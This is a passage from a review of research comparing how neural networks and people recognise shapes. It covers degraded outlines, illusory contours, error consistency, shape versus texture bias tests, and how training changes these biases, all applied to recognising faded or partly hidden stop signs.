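In *Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception* (2023), Tang and Ley ran a similar test on networks, using regular polygons from triangles to octagons. They erased between 10% and 70% of each polygon's perimeter, with gaps centred either on the corners or on the midpoints of the sides. An octagon with half its perimeter erased keeps either the middle half of every side or eight separate corners with short arms.

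Tang and Ley trained four networks to classify whole polygons with over 99.7% accuracy, then tested them on polygons with parts of their outlines missing. Two CNNs and MLP-Mixer, which is neither a CNN nor a transformer, did worse when the middles of the sides were missing than when the corners were. The vision transformer did about equally badly in both cases. Tang and Ley conclude that networks depend on edges, while people depend on corners.

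The octagon, the shape of a stop sign, doesn't fit this conclusion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by ResNet-18, one of the CNNs, after pretraining on ImageNet.

| Perimeter erased | Octagon, sides broken | Octagon, corners missing | Hexagon, sides broken | Hexagon, corners missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100.0 | 82.3 | 0.2 | 87.0 |
| 40% | 94.7 | 60.5 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| 50% | 92.9 | 55.6 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
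| 60% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Missing corners did more harm for octagons, as in Biederman's experiments, but less for hexagons. The hexagon results may also explain the octagon results, because Tang and Ley found that networks tend to fall back on a single class as the damage increases. If ResNet-18 labelled most broken many-sided shapes as octagons, it would score well on octagons and near zero on hexagons without recognising either. Its perfect scores on triangles with 60% of the perimeter missing are suspect for the same reason, since it misclassified almost every shape with five or more sides at that level.

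The contrast with people is weaker than Tang and Ley suggest. They tested no people, and compared MLP-Mixer's results on polygons with Biederman's old results on drawings of objects, each shown to people for 100 milliseconds. A regular octagon also has no inward corners and no parts to separate, so the main argument of Biederman's theory doesn't apply to it. To settle this, researchers would need to show people the same broken polygons, first briefly and then with no time limit.

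Still, the networks classified whole polygons almost perfectly, while most of them failed on shapes with gaps that a person could fill in with a ruler. A network that recognises an intact octagon may therefore fail to recognise a broken one, such as the outline of a stop sign behind a railing.

### Illusory contours and hidden parts

People often see an edge across a gap where none is drawn. A Kanizsa square consists of four black discs, each with a wedge cut out, placed at the corners of a square. Most people see a pale square on top of the discs, with sides running between them. Turning the discs slightly makes these imagined sides bulge outwards or bend inwards, so the square looks fat or thin.

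Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*, tested whether AlexNet fills in the sides too. They retrained only its last layer to sort the squares into fat and thin, using pictures with real lines drawn between the discs. They then added enough random noise to the test pictures to lower the network's accuracy to about 75%, and recorded its responses to 100,000 noisy pictures. If random specks at a spot push the answer towards "fat", the network must be using that spot.

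AlexNet's answers depended on both the discs and the lines when real lines were present, but only on the discs when the lines were absent. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, people's answers also depended on specks in the empty gap between the discs, where they saw the imagined side. AlexNet could do the task from the angle of each disc alone and apparently did so, even though all its training pictures had informative lines in the gap.

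People seem to use the same mechanism to continue an outline behind an obstacle, so a network without it has to recognise a half-hidden sign from whatever remains visible. In one example from Baker and colleagues, VGG-19 gave "lion" a probability of 0.777 for a lion behind thin cage bars. After the researchers added four wide black bars, the probability fell to 0.002 and "lion" dropped to 75th place. They also cite tests with several obstacles per picture, in which leading networks of the time averaged between 20% and 35%.

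Those figures cover only networks. The MIT test of half-hidden road signs included people, but most of their lead over the machine came from finding the signs rather than naming them, so the test offers little evidence about completing outlines. Red paint or letters visible between the branches may also identify a sign without its full outline. Completing the outline should matter more when the sign is both partly hidden and bleached.

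### Whether people and networks fail on the same images

Two viewers can have the same accuracy and make quite different mistakes. If they rely on the same cues, they should tend to fail on the same images. Error consistency measures this tendency with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both viewers are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Expected agreement is the amount their accuracies alone would produce.

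Suppose a person and a network each classify 1,000 signs with 90% accuracy, so each makes 100 errors. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the signs and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. If 55 of each one's errors are on the same signs, they disagree on 45 + 45 = 90 signs and agree on 91%, so κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. If they shared only ten errors, κ would be 0, although they would still agree on 82% of the signs. It would be 1 if they shared all 100 errors and −0.11 if they shared none.

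The published GTSRB results allow a rough estimate of how much human and machine errors overlap on real signs. The winning committee misclassified about 68 images and the best person about 99. The statistic in McNemar's test is roughly the square of the difference between these counts, divided by the number of images that only the committee or only the person got right. A p-value of 0.014 implies about 140 to 160 such images, which leaves about 4 to 14 errors in common. If the errors were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 0.5 images, so the two shared some difficulties, but kappa was only about 0.04 to 0.16. We would expect this if the person struggled mostly with small speed limit signs and the committee with an overexposed right-of-way sign.

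Van Dyck and Gruber used rank correlations instead of kappa to compare patterns of misclassification. The correlation between people and the average of the three networks was 0.46 for the medium whirl, but between 0.14 and 0.29 in the other conditions, too low to be statistically significant. AlexNet's errors didn't correlate significantly with those of the other two networks either, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily indicate a difference between people and machines.

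Low consistency between a person and a network doesn't identify the cue behind the difference. Lapses of attention also lower consistency, since a person who clicks the wrong icon adds an error that no network will share. High consistency can also mislead. Nearly everyone misidentifies tiny, blurred images, so these would raise kappa even between two viewers who relied on different cues. The most useful benchmark is the consistency between two people, because it shows how much agreement is possible given human inattention and guesswork.

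### Where current models stand

Current vision-language models are far more capable than AlexNet and its successors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of them 544 questions that most people find easy. Some are pure text, and 58% include a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer each of four versions of a question correctly on all four tries.

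Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). In 16% of cases where a model failed a question, the error involved something partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over. Another AI model assigned these causes, and a second one attributed nearly the same share to perception.

In the strict test, reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort lowered its score by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only three on visual ones. This suggests that a model that misperceives a picture usually can't correct the mistake by reasoning for longer.

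People and models had trouble with different kinds of questions. In the larger pool from which Kelly and colleagues drew the exam, people did best on visual questions (84%) and worst on mathematical ones (76%). On the final questions, models averaged 83% on visual questions and 98% on mathematical ones. Models also did no better on the questions that all four human testers solved (89%) than on those that one tester missed (93%).

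The exam overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because it includes only questions that at least one model got wrong while the exam was being built. Question selection also affects the human scores. Individual testers got 90.8% of the final questions right, which is below the best models, but the exam kept only questions that at least three of the four testers had solved.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests vision alone. Three people had to answer each of its 2,876 questions correctly before it was included, and the team then removed questions that were easy for models. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, answered 65.6% of the questions correctly at least once in three tries. It scored 89.9% on recognising shapes but 68.9% on recognising contours, where the eight models averaged 39.5%. Selecting questions this way guarantees a large gap between models and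 people, so the differences between skills are more informative than the total score.

In an example similar to the silhouette experiments, a picture made of zigzag stripes contains a hidden panda, which people can see from its overall form. Four leading models answered cat, tiger or fox in all their attempts. Su and colleagues attribute these answers to local details such as the shape of the ears and the colour of the stripes. This is only one picture, chosen because the models failed on it, but it shows that a model can still miss a global shape that people see.

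Neither test adds damage in graded steps, so they don't establish how quickly a current model's accuracy would fall as a sign fades. Another of Su and colleagues' examples suggests how such a model might read worn lettering. All four models read the misspelled word "cirto" in a speech bubble as "grito", Spanish for "shout", which suits the picture. The same tendency would help with a stop sign whose O had worn away, because only one word fits, but not with a speed limit sign whose first digit had faded, since 30 and 80 are both plausible.

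## Shape, texture and colour set against each other or removed

A photograph of a cat shows both outline and fur, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which a network used. Researchers have tried to separate the two with cue-conflict and cue-suppression tests. In a cue-conflict test, they combine the outline of one class with the surface of another and see which class the network chooses. In a cue-suppression test, they weaken one cue, leave the others as intact as they can, and measure how far accuracy falls. Cue-conflict tests came first and convinced many people that networks rely on texture. Suppression tests on similar networks have since given mixed evidence on this. A bleached stop sign is much more like a suppression test than a cue-conflict test.

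### Making images with conflicting cues

The best-known conflict test is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The team started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of the 16 categories in the earlier distortion experiments, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. Manufactured objects often have plain surfaces, so the team used many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

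They then combined the pictures by style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another. A trained CNN processes both. From the object picture, the program records how strongly each of the network's filters responds at each position, which preserves the layout. From the texture picture, it records only how strongly each pair of filters responds together, added up over the whole image:

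G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) × F_j(p)

Here F_i(p) is the response of filter i at position p. G sums over all positions, so it describes a picture's texture but not where anything is. The program adjusts the pixels of a new image until its responses resemble those of the object picture and its G resembles that of the texture picture. One image made this way has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant.

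The team made 1,280 such images. In 80 of them both cues belong to the same category, so these don't count towards the score. Ten people classified the images by the same timed procedure as in the distortion experiments, clicking on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

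| Viewer | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |

ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant, with 64% confidence. All four networks date from 2015 or earlier, so the table is now mainly of historical interest, but the test became the standard way to measure how much a network uses shape.

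Geirhos and colleagues had first removed texture altogether. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, but distribution shift could explain this, as it could in similar tests by Baker and colleagues. Geirhos and colleagues then made conflict images because these look more like photographs.

### Answers that the ratio leaves out

Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose a network classifies 100 conflict images and gives 40 answers that match the shape, 10 that match the texture and 50 that match neither. Its shape bias is 40 / (40 + 10) = 80%. A network with 80 shape answers and 20 texture answers also scores 80%, although it recognises twice as many shapes.

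The score can also rise even if a network gets no better at using shape. If its answers go from 40 shape and 40 texture to 40 shape and 10 texture, its shape bias rises from 50% to 80% only because it has become worse at recognising textures.

Networks often give answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a range of CNNs on the original conflict images. When the networks could choose any ImageNet class, on average 4% of their answers matched the shape and 21% the texture. Restricting them to the benchmark's categories raised the figures to 20% and 30%, but half the answers still matched neither. The restriction also hides mistakes. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list makes the network appear to have recognised the cat.

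Details of the procedure affect the score too. On the same set of images, AlexNet's shape bias was 42.9% in the original study and 26.4% in this one, while ResNet-50's was 22% in both. The two teams may have used different trained copies of AlexNet or grouped the ImageNet classes differently.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Kim and colleagues tested six vision transformers trained on ImageNet, including two hybrids with convolutional layers. For all six, texture accounted for roughly two thirds to four fifths of the answers that matched a cue, even though a vision transformer can compare distant parts of an image from its first layer, which might be expected to favour global shape.

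Models trained with language have a higher shape bias. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured a shape bias of about 60% in a large CLIP model and between 52.9% and 73.8% in vision-language models answering multiple-choice questions. These vision-language models were from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, so the figures don't describe the best current systems. Language may be part of the cause, because *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found a marked shift towards shape in classifiers given language guidance during training.

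The wording of the question also affected the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, which ranged from 49% to 72% across prompts. Instructions can shift people's shape bias too, but only partly. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and name the texture, the participants' shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%.

In the newest comparison, *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) collected ten human answers per image from more than 54,000 people and tested open-weight models including Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4. The study includes some conflicts related to shape against texture, but doesn't test that conflict itself. Some of the images combined the coarse light and dark areas of one object with the fine detail of another. People chose the object shown in the coarse areas 79.5% of the time, while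 no model did so more than 61% of the time.

This suggests that current models still give less weight to coarse form than people do. But fine detail includes sharp outlines as well as texture, so a model that chose the finely drawn object may have been using its shape. People also see mainly the coarse object when a picture is small or far away, so screen size may explain some of the difference.

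In another test of conflicting cues, the team printed the name of one object over a picture of a different one. People named the pictured object 67.5% of the time. The smallest version of Qwen3.5 did so 29.4% of the time and the 27-billion-parameter version 96.5%. Prompts could make the models tested follow either the word or the picture almost every time. Whether a vision-language model favours text or pictures therefore varies with the model version and the prompt, so it is hard to predict how one would treat an octagon with an unexpected word on it.

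### Unrecognisable textures and busy backgrounds

A conflict test is fair only if the viewer can recognise both cues. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in the original images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time.

Participants also agreed with one another less about the textures than about the shapes. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among many people and corrects for chance in the same way as the error-consistency score, was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures.

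In the original study, people recognised almost all the texture pictures before style transfer, so the process itself seems to have made the textures harder to identify. This is plausible because style transfer matches the responses of a CNN, so it preserves the surface features that such a network detects, whether or not a person would notice them. The 95.9% figure for people therefore partly reflects textures they couldn't name. People and networks still differ here, but some of the difference is in what they can recognise, not in which of two clear cues they prefer.

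Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised further objections in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. People responded by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. The transferred "texture" also carried colour and pieces of outline, so answers that matched it may have depended little on texture. Style transfer also applied the texture to both the object and the background, so the image contained much more texture than shape.

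In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the background by clearing the texture from around the object and leaving the object unchanged. Shape bias rose consistently and substantially across 86 models. For ordinary networks, clearing the background raised shape bias about as much as training on stylised images did. Part of the texture bias in the original test was therefore a response to the amount of texture in the picture.

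### Separate scores for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which shows a network one cue at a time. For shape, a program cuts out the object, blurs its surface and draws its main contours in white on black. For texture, it cuts small patches from inside the object and rearranges them, so that none of the outline remains. The images cover ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and brain coral. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

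A network chooses from its full list of classes, and its score depends on how high the right one ranks:

sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct class)

A correct first choice scores 1, a correct second choice 0.5 and a correct tenth choice 0.1. Shape and texture have separate scores, so a network can do well on both or badly on both. The table compares these scores with shape bias on the original conflict images.

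| Network | Shape bias (%) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 6.5 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 73.8 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| InceptionV3 | 50.4 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| CMT-B (transformer hybrid) | 29.9 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

BagNet-9 is a useful check on the new scores because by design it cannot use any region wider than nine pixels, so it should be almost insensitive to shape. Its scores match that expectation. ResNet-50 looks strongly biased towards texture in the conflict test, but it recognises isolated shapes and textures about equally well.

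The adversarially trained ResNet-50 learned from images altered by search to mislead it. Its shape bias is more than three times that of the ordinary ResNet-50, yet it recognises fewer isolated shapes. This is good evidence that a high shape bias can be a misleading measure of how well a network recognises shapes. Conversely, CMT-B has a low shape bias but the best shape sensitivity in the table.

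REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its shape images are white contours on black, which differ from the photographs a network is trained on, and this distribution shift could lower the network's shape score. The shape and texture scores also come from different objects, so a difference between them may arise because hourglasses are easier or harder to recognise than strawberries. No image contains both cues, so the test measures which cues a network can use, but not which it would use if both were present.

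### The same pieces in a different arrangement

Doshi and colleagues instead used visual anagrams, sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another. They made them with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the program estimated what to remove to get, say, a wolf, then rearranged the pieces and estimated what to remove to get an elephant. It combined the two estimates, so the same pieces gradually formed both pictures.

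The two pictures have the same local textures and colours, so a network that ignores the arrangement of the pieces can't tell them apart. A network scores a point only if it identifies both animals. There are nine animals to choose from, so guessing gets both right for one pair in 81, or about 1.2%.

ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. An ordinary vision transformer scored 23.6%, and SigLIP, a vision transformer trained on captioned pictures, scored 77.8%, although the two are about equally accurate on ImageNet. The best models came close to the human score. Because a model had to name both animals, low scores understate how often it recognised individual pictures. If ResNet-50's successes on the two pictures were independent, it would have recognised about 41% of the individual pictures.

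A network might succeed by using only the joins between pieces, where the two arrangements differ. BagNets can use the joins but not the whole animal, and they scored only 1.4% to 5.5%, so the joins alone are evidently not enough for a high score.

The team also investigated how DINOv2, a transformer that scored 61.1%, recognises these animals. When they restricted the middle layers so that each patch could exchange information only with patches up to two steps away, the score dropped sharply. Blocking exchange with those nearby patches instead made little difference. The model apparently combines information from widely separated parts of the picture, as a viewer must do to see that eight corners form an octagon.

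Across the 86 models, the anagram score also correlated more strongly with robustness to noise (0.81) than shape bias did (0.62). However, the test has only 72 pairs, so one pair changes a score by 1.4 points. The images are also all computer-generated paintings of animals. An octagon is a much simpler shape than a wolf, and a network that fails on anagrams might still learn the octagon from thousands of stop signs.

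### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a viewer lost when a cue was weakened, instead of setting cues against each other. They used 800 ImageNet photographs in the same 16 categories. They cut each picture into tiles and shuffled them, using nine tiles to disrupt global shape and 36 to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine patterns but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

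Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph. The pictures again appeared briefly, but people chose from written names instead of icons and could also click "not clear". The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| Viewer | Nine tiles (%) | 36 tiles (%) | Smoothed texture (%) | Greyscale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
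| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling 36 tiles did by far the most harm, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. They suggest that this reliance had looked like a texture bias in the conflict test. The networks also resemble people more than the conflict test implied. People were the most robust in every column, but the order of difficulty was much the same for both, and CLIP came within about three points of people on every cue.

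Shuffling nine large tiles destroys the outline of a dog, but people still kept 96.5% of their accuracy (first column), probably because a tile containing the dog's head is enough. Since hardly anyone needed global shape to recognise these photographs, the result is weak evidence about how people use it. A bleached octagonal sign has no part as distinctive as a dog's head, and any one of its corners could belong to many other objects.

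The basic ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy when texture was smoothed than when the image was cut into nine shuffled tiles, so the claim that it relies more on shape than on texture depends entirely on the 36-tile test. That test also adds false edges where the tiles meet. Modern training often includes cutting out or mixing parts of images, which may prepare a network for these edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

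### How much damage counts as equal

Burgert and colleagues' comparison is fair only if they removed shape and texture to a similar degree. By their own measurements, shuffling 36 tiles left 18% of an image's shape information, while the bilateral filter left 52% of its texture information. These percentages measure different things and aren't exactly comparable, but the shape damage looks more severe.

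In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both kinds of damage on one scale. They first noted that shifting a picture five pixels sideways greatly lowers the standard shape measurements without making the object any harder to recognise. Changes in these measurements are therefore a poor guide to how much useful information an image has lost.

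Their alternative measures how well the categories remain separated. A program describes every image with a fixed set of simple features and calculates J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage score is

SDI = 1 − J(damaged images) / J(clean images)

If damage lowers J from 2.0 to 1.2, for example, the SDI is 0.4. The team then compared networks on images with similar SDI values, some blurred, which reduces texture, and others with a bent grid, which distorts shape.

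All five CNNs lost more accuracy on the blurred images. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

But the later study also changed the kinds of damage. It used blur instead of a bilateral filter, and blur removes more of the outline. By one of its measures, the blurred images had lost over 40% of their shape information, so some of the accuracy attributed to texture may be due to shape. It also bent pictures instead of shuffling them, which does less damage because neighbouring parts stay together. Both changes make texture look more important than it did in the earlier study.

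The team also fitted the common scale to the same 800 clean images that serve as its reference, which probably exaggerates how well separated the clean categories are. The scale depends on simple features that people and modern networks may not use.

The two studies show that whether shape or texture ranks higher depends heavily on how the experimenter removes each. Matching the severity of the damage improves the method, but to settle the dispute someone would have to match severity across Burgert and colleagues' own shuffles and filters.

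### Gratings, dots and small pieces of contour

Photographs contain many cues at once, so Kayyam (2026) used much simpler pictures in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Kayyam trained small networks to tell squares from circles in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Every square contained a striped grating and every circle a pattern of dots. The size and position of the shapes varied at random, so a network could solve the task from shape or texture but not from location.

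After training on 5,000 images, the networks classified new images of the same kind almost perfectly. Kayyam then swapped the textures, putting dots in the squares and gratings in the circles. Accuracy fell sharply because the networks classified the images by texture. They also did better on images with only a texture than on images with only a shape, so in this case setting the cues against each other and removing one of them led to the same conclusion.

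Kayyam argues in the abstract that earlier evidence for shape bias mostly reflects sensitivity to fragments of contour. If so, the paper conflicts less with Burgert and colleagues than the titles suggest, because the same CNN could rely on local shape, as Burgert and colleagues found, and still favour texture over global shape, as Kayyam found.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. A dot in a dotted pattern is a small closed contour, so a filter that detects it could be said to detect either local shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues had the same difficulty with rows of bottles, which they counted as texture although each bottle has an outline. A network that responds to short pieces of contour wherever they occur would be classed as texture-biased in one study and shape-biased in another.

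Kayyam goes further and blames the design of CNNs, whose small filters favour local detail and whose later layers discard exact positions. The experiment doesn't establish this. A vision transformer and a simple network with no convolutional filters also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so small filters can't be the whole explanation. Stripes and dots may have been easier to learn than the difference between a small square and a small circle. The texture-only images also had texture all over, which gave the networks more of that cue than they had during training.

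As in this experiment, the cues in road signs occur together in training, so a network can classify the signs by learning only the easiest cue.

### Colour and the kind of picture

Colour has usually mattered least in tests on everyday photographs. On Burgert and colleagues' greyscale images, people kept 99.9% of their accuracy and the 12 networks tested kept between 86% and 99%. Jiang and colleagues tested ten models on greyscale, blurred and distorted images, and greyscale did the least harm to every model.

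This result doesn't hold for all kinds of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five collections each of everyday, medical and satellite images, then weakened one cue at a time. To compare collections with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the accuracy on the original images.

Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical collections, where the colour of stained tissue or skin can help with diagnosis. It made no difference on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture than the other networks did, probably because fields and housing estates look like repeating patterns from above. They also lost accuracy without colour.

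The network design was the same throughout, so the differences came from the images and the classes. In the single-shape experiments on German signs, the choice of classes also affected which cues the networks used. We should therefore expect a sign classifier to use colour more than an ImageNet classifier does, because road authorities choose sign colours to convey meaning. The covering experiments on German signs support this, although the greyscale entry in the GTSRB contest did well without colour.

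Greyscale images test only the loss of colour. False colour can do much more harm, as the tinted primates showed. The 2026 study of vision-language models placed three objects in one image, one each in the red, green and blue channels. People named the object in the green channel 71% of the time, and every model also favoured green, though less strongly. This preference reflects how much each channel contributes to the visible detail and doesn't show whether a viewer uses redness to identify an object. It may still matter for a fading stop sign. Red and white both look bright in the red channel, so the white letters stand out mainly in green and blue, and that contrast is lost as the red ink fades.

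### Preference and dependence on a bleached sign

Conflict tests measure preference, meaning which cue a classifier or person follows when two cues disagree, while suppression tests measure dependence, meaning how much accuracy falls when a cue is removed. Preference and dependence can differ widely.

Suppose a classifier gives "stop sign" three points for red and two for an octagon, gives "mandatory sign" three points for blue and two for a disc, and chooses the class with more points. A blue octagon gets two points as a stop sign and three as a mandatory sign, so the classifier chooses "mandatory sign". It would favour colour over shape in every such conflict. But an octagon with no colour gets two points as a stop sign and none as a mandatory sign, so removing colour doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy on stop signs.

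A detector that used the same points but reported a sign only if the total reached 2.5 would miss the colourless octagon, which scores two. It would therefore depend on colour, even though it would weigh colour and shape as the classifier does.

A bleached stop sign has lost its red without gaining the colour of another sign, so how much a network depends on colour is more relevant than which cue it follows when cues conflict. A network with a low shape bias might recognise the faded octagon more easily than one with a high shape bias. The 95.9% shape bias found in people does not directly apply either, because it was measured on images of animals and objects given the textures of other things.

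Damage sometimes does create a conflict, as when rust adds a texture or red fades to orange. A sign that fades to white may also gain evidence for another class. American speed limit signs are white, so if the classifier above also gave "speed limit" three points for white, the bleached octagon would get two points as a stop sign and three as a speed limit sign.

The results for single cues may also understate the harm of bleaching, which weakens a sign's colour and lettering at once. In additional tests on everyday photographs, Burgert and colleagues removed two cues at once. Networks were most accurate when only shape remained, less accurate with only texture, and lost almost all their accuracy with only colour. The corresponding test for a stop sign would remove both the red and the word, leaving the octagon, at sizes where its corners are still visible.

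## What changes in training reveal about the causes of the gap

A network might fail to recognise a stop sign without its red colour and lettering because it could classify the training images without using the outline, or because its design makes outlines hard to learn. Researchers try to separate such causes by changing how networks are trained and repeating the tests. Nearly all of this work again uses everyday objects instead of road signs.

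### Rival explanations and their predictions

According to the data explanation, networks learn whatever best predicts the label in their training images. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that the texture bias of CNNs is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". By the same explanation, people use shape because it was a reliable way to identify objects in the world they grew up in.

According to the architecture explanation, which Kayyam supports, the design of CNNs favours local detail. Baker and colleagues concluded that networks trained to recognise objects "do not appear to represent global shape at all". This conclusion fits the architecture explanation but does not explain why the networks lack global shape.

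*Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) offers a human-constraint explanation. It suggests that people look for some features and overlook others because of limits such as working memory, and because of biases that are innate or acquired early in life. Training a network on labelled photographs doesn't give it these constraints.

| Explanation | Networks with new training images | People learning new categories |
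|---|---|---|
| Data | Switch to whatever now predicts the label | Switch too |
| Architecture | Still favour local detail | No clear prediction |
| Human constraints | Switch | Keep using global features |

More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, the architecture might make local detail easier to learn, and the training images might give the network no reason to learn anything else.

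### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues tested the data explanation by making texture useless for identifying objects. They converted every ImageNet photograph to the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, which kept most of the object's outline but replaced its texture. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same network trained on ordinary photographs.

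BagNet-9, which can only use image regions up to nine pixels wide, helps to explain the difference. When it was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the correct class was among its top five predictions 70% of the time. When it was trained on stylised images, the figure was 10%. Small patches of surface are therefore enough to classify much of ImageNet, so a network trained on it doesn't need to learn much about outlines.

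The bias changed although the design stayed the same, which is strong evidence against a simple version of the architecture explanation. It doesn't show that the network learned global shape. The stylised network was more accurate than the ordinary one on nearly every kind of distorted image, but less accurate on blurred images. Blur removes fine edges and leaves the overall form, so a network that had learned that form should have coped well. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges. Much of its 81% shape bias may therefore reflect local shape.

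Training on stylised and ordinary images together improved accuracy on 13 of 15 kinds of simulated damage, including fog, frost and low contrast. The team attributed this improvement to greater use of shape, because noise, rain and snow disturb textures more easily than outlines.

### Shape bias and robustness

Stylised images also differ from one another much more than ordinary photographs do, and that variety might be what makes a network robust. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues separated the two possibilities in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021). They trained copies of ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes, using several kinds of altered image, including edge maps, which show an object's contours in white on black and have no texture. Every copy that began with altered images then had further training that included ordinary photographs,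 and all reached about 87% accuracy on clean pictures.

The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape or by texture, and its average accuracy on 15 kinds of damage.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on damaged images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
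| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but made the network slightly less robust. Training on the blended images gave the best robustness with relatively few shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles make a network robust and that the extra shape bias is a by-product.

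They describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the stylised one, but it only gave a larger number of shape answers. By the usual ratio, the stylised network scores 34 / 36 = 94% and the edge-map network 46 / 61 = 75%. The main conclusion still holds, because the edge-map network was less robust than the ordinary network despite scoring far above its 22%.

In another experiment, the team kept all the filters of the ordinary network fixed and adjusted only the settings that rescale and shift its internal signals. Adjusting these on blurred images raised the network's accuracy on blur from 43% to 77%. Adjusting them on stylised images instead raised its shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The filters had evidently picked up useful information about shape from ordinary photographs, but the network gave it little weight. Similarly, the probes on German sign classifiers found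 outlines and colours in the inner layers whether or not the networks used them.

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. Shape bias did not predict robustness to damage across the whole group. Among the copies that were not adversarially trained, those with more shape bias did somewhat better on images such as sketches and paintings, which lack the usual textures. One copy trained on 100 million extra photographs had a shape bias of 0.21, the same as the basic version, so more data of the same kind doesn't necessarily change the bias.

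They also found that accuracy on ordinary photographs fell steadily as shape bias rose. Shape bias also falls when a network gets better at using texture, so this result does not show that using shape makes a network less accurate. Kim and colleagues, who score the two cues separately, found that more accurate networks made more use of both.

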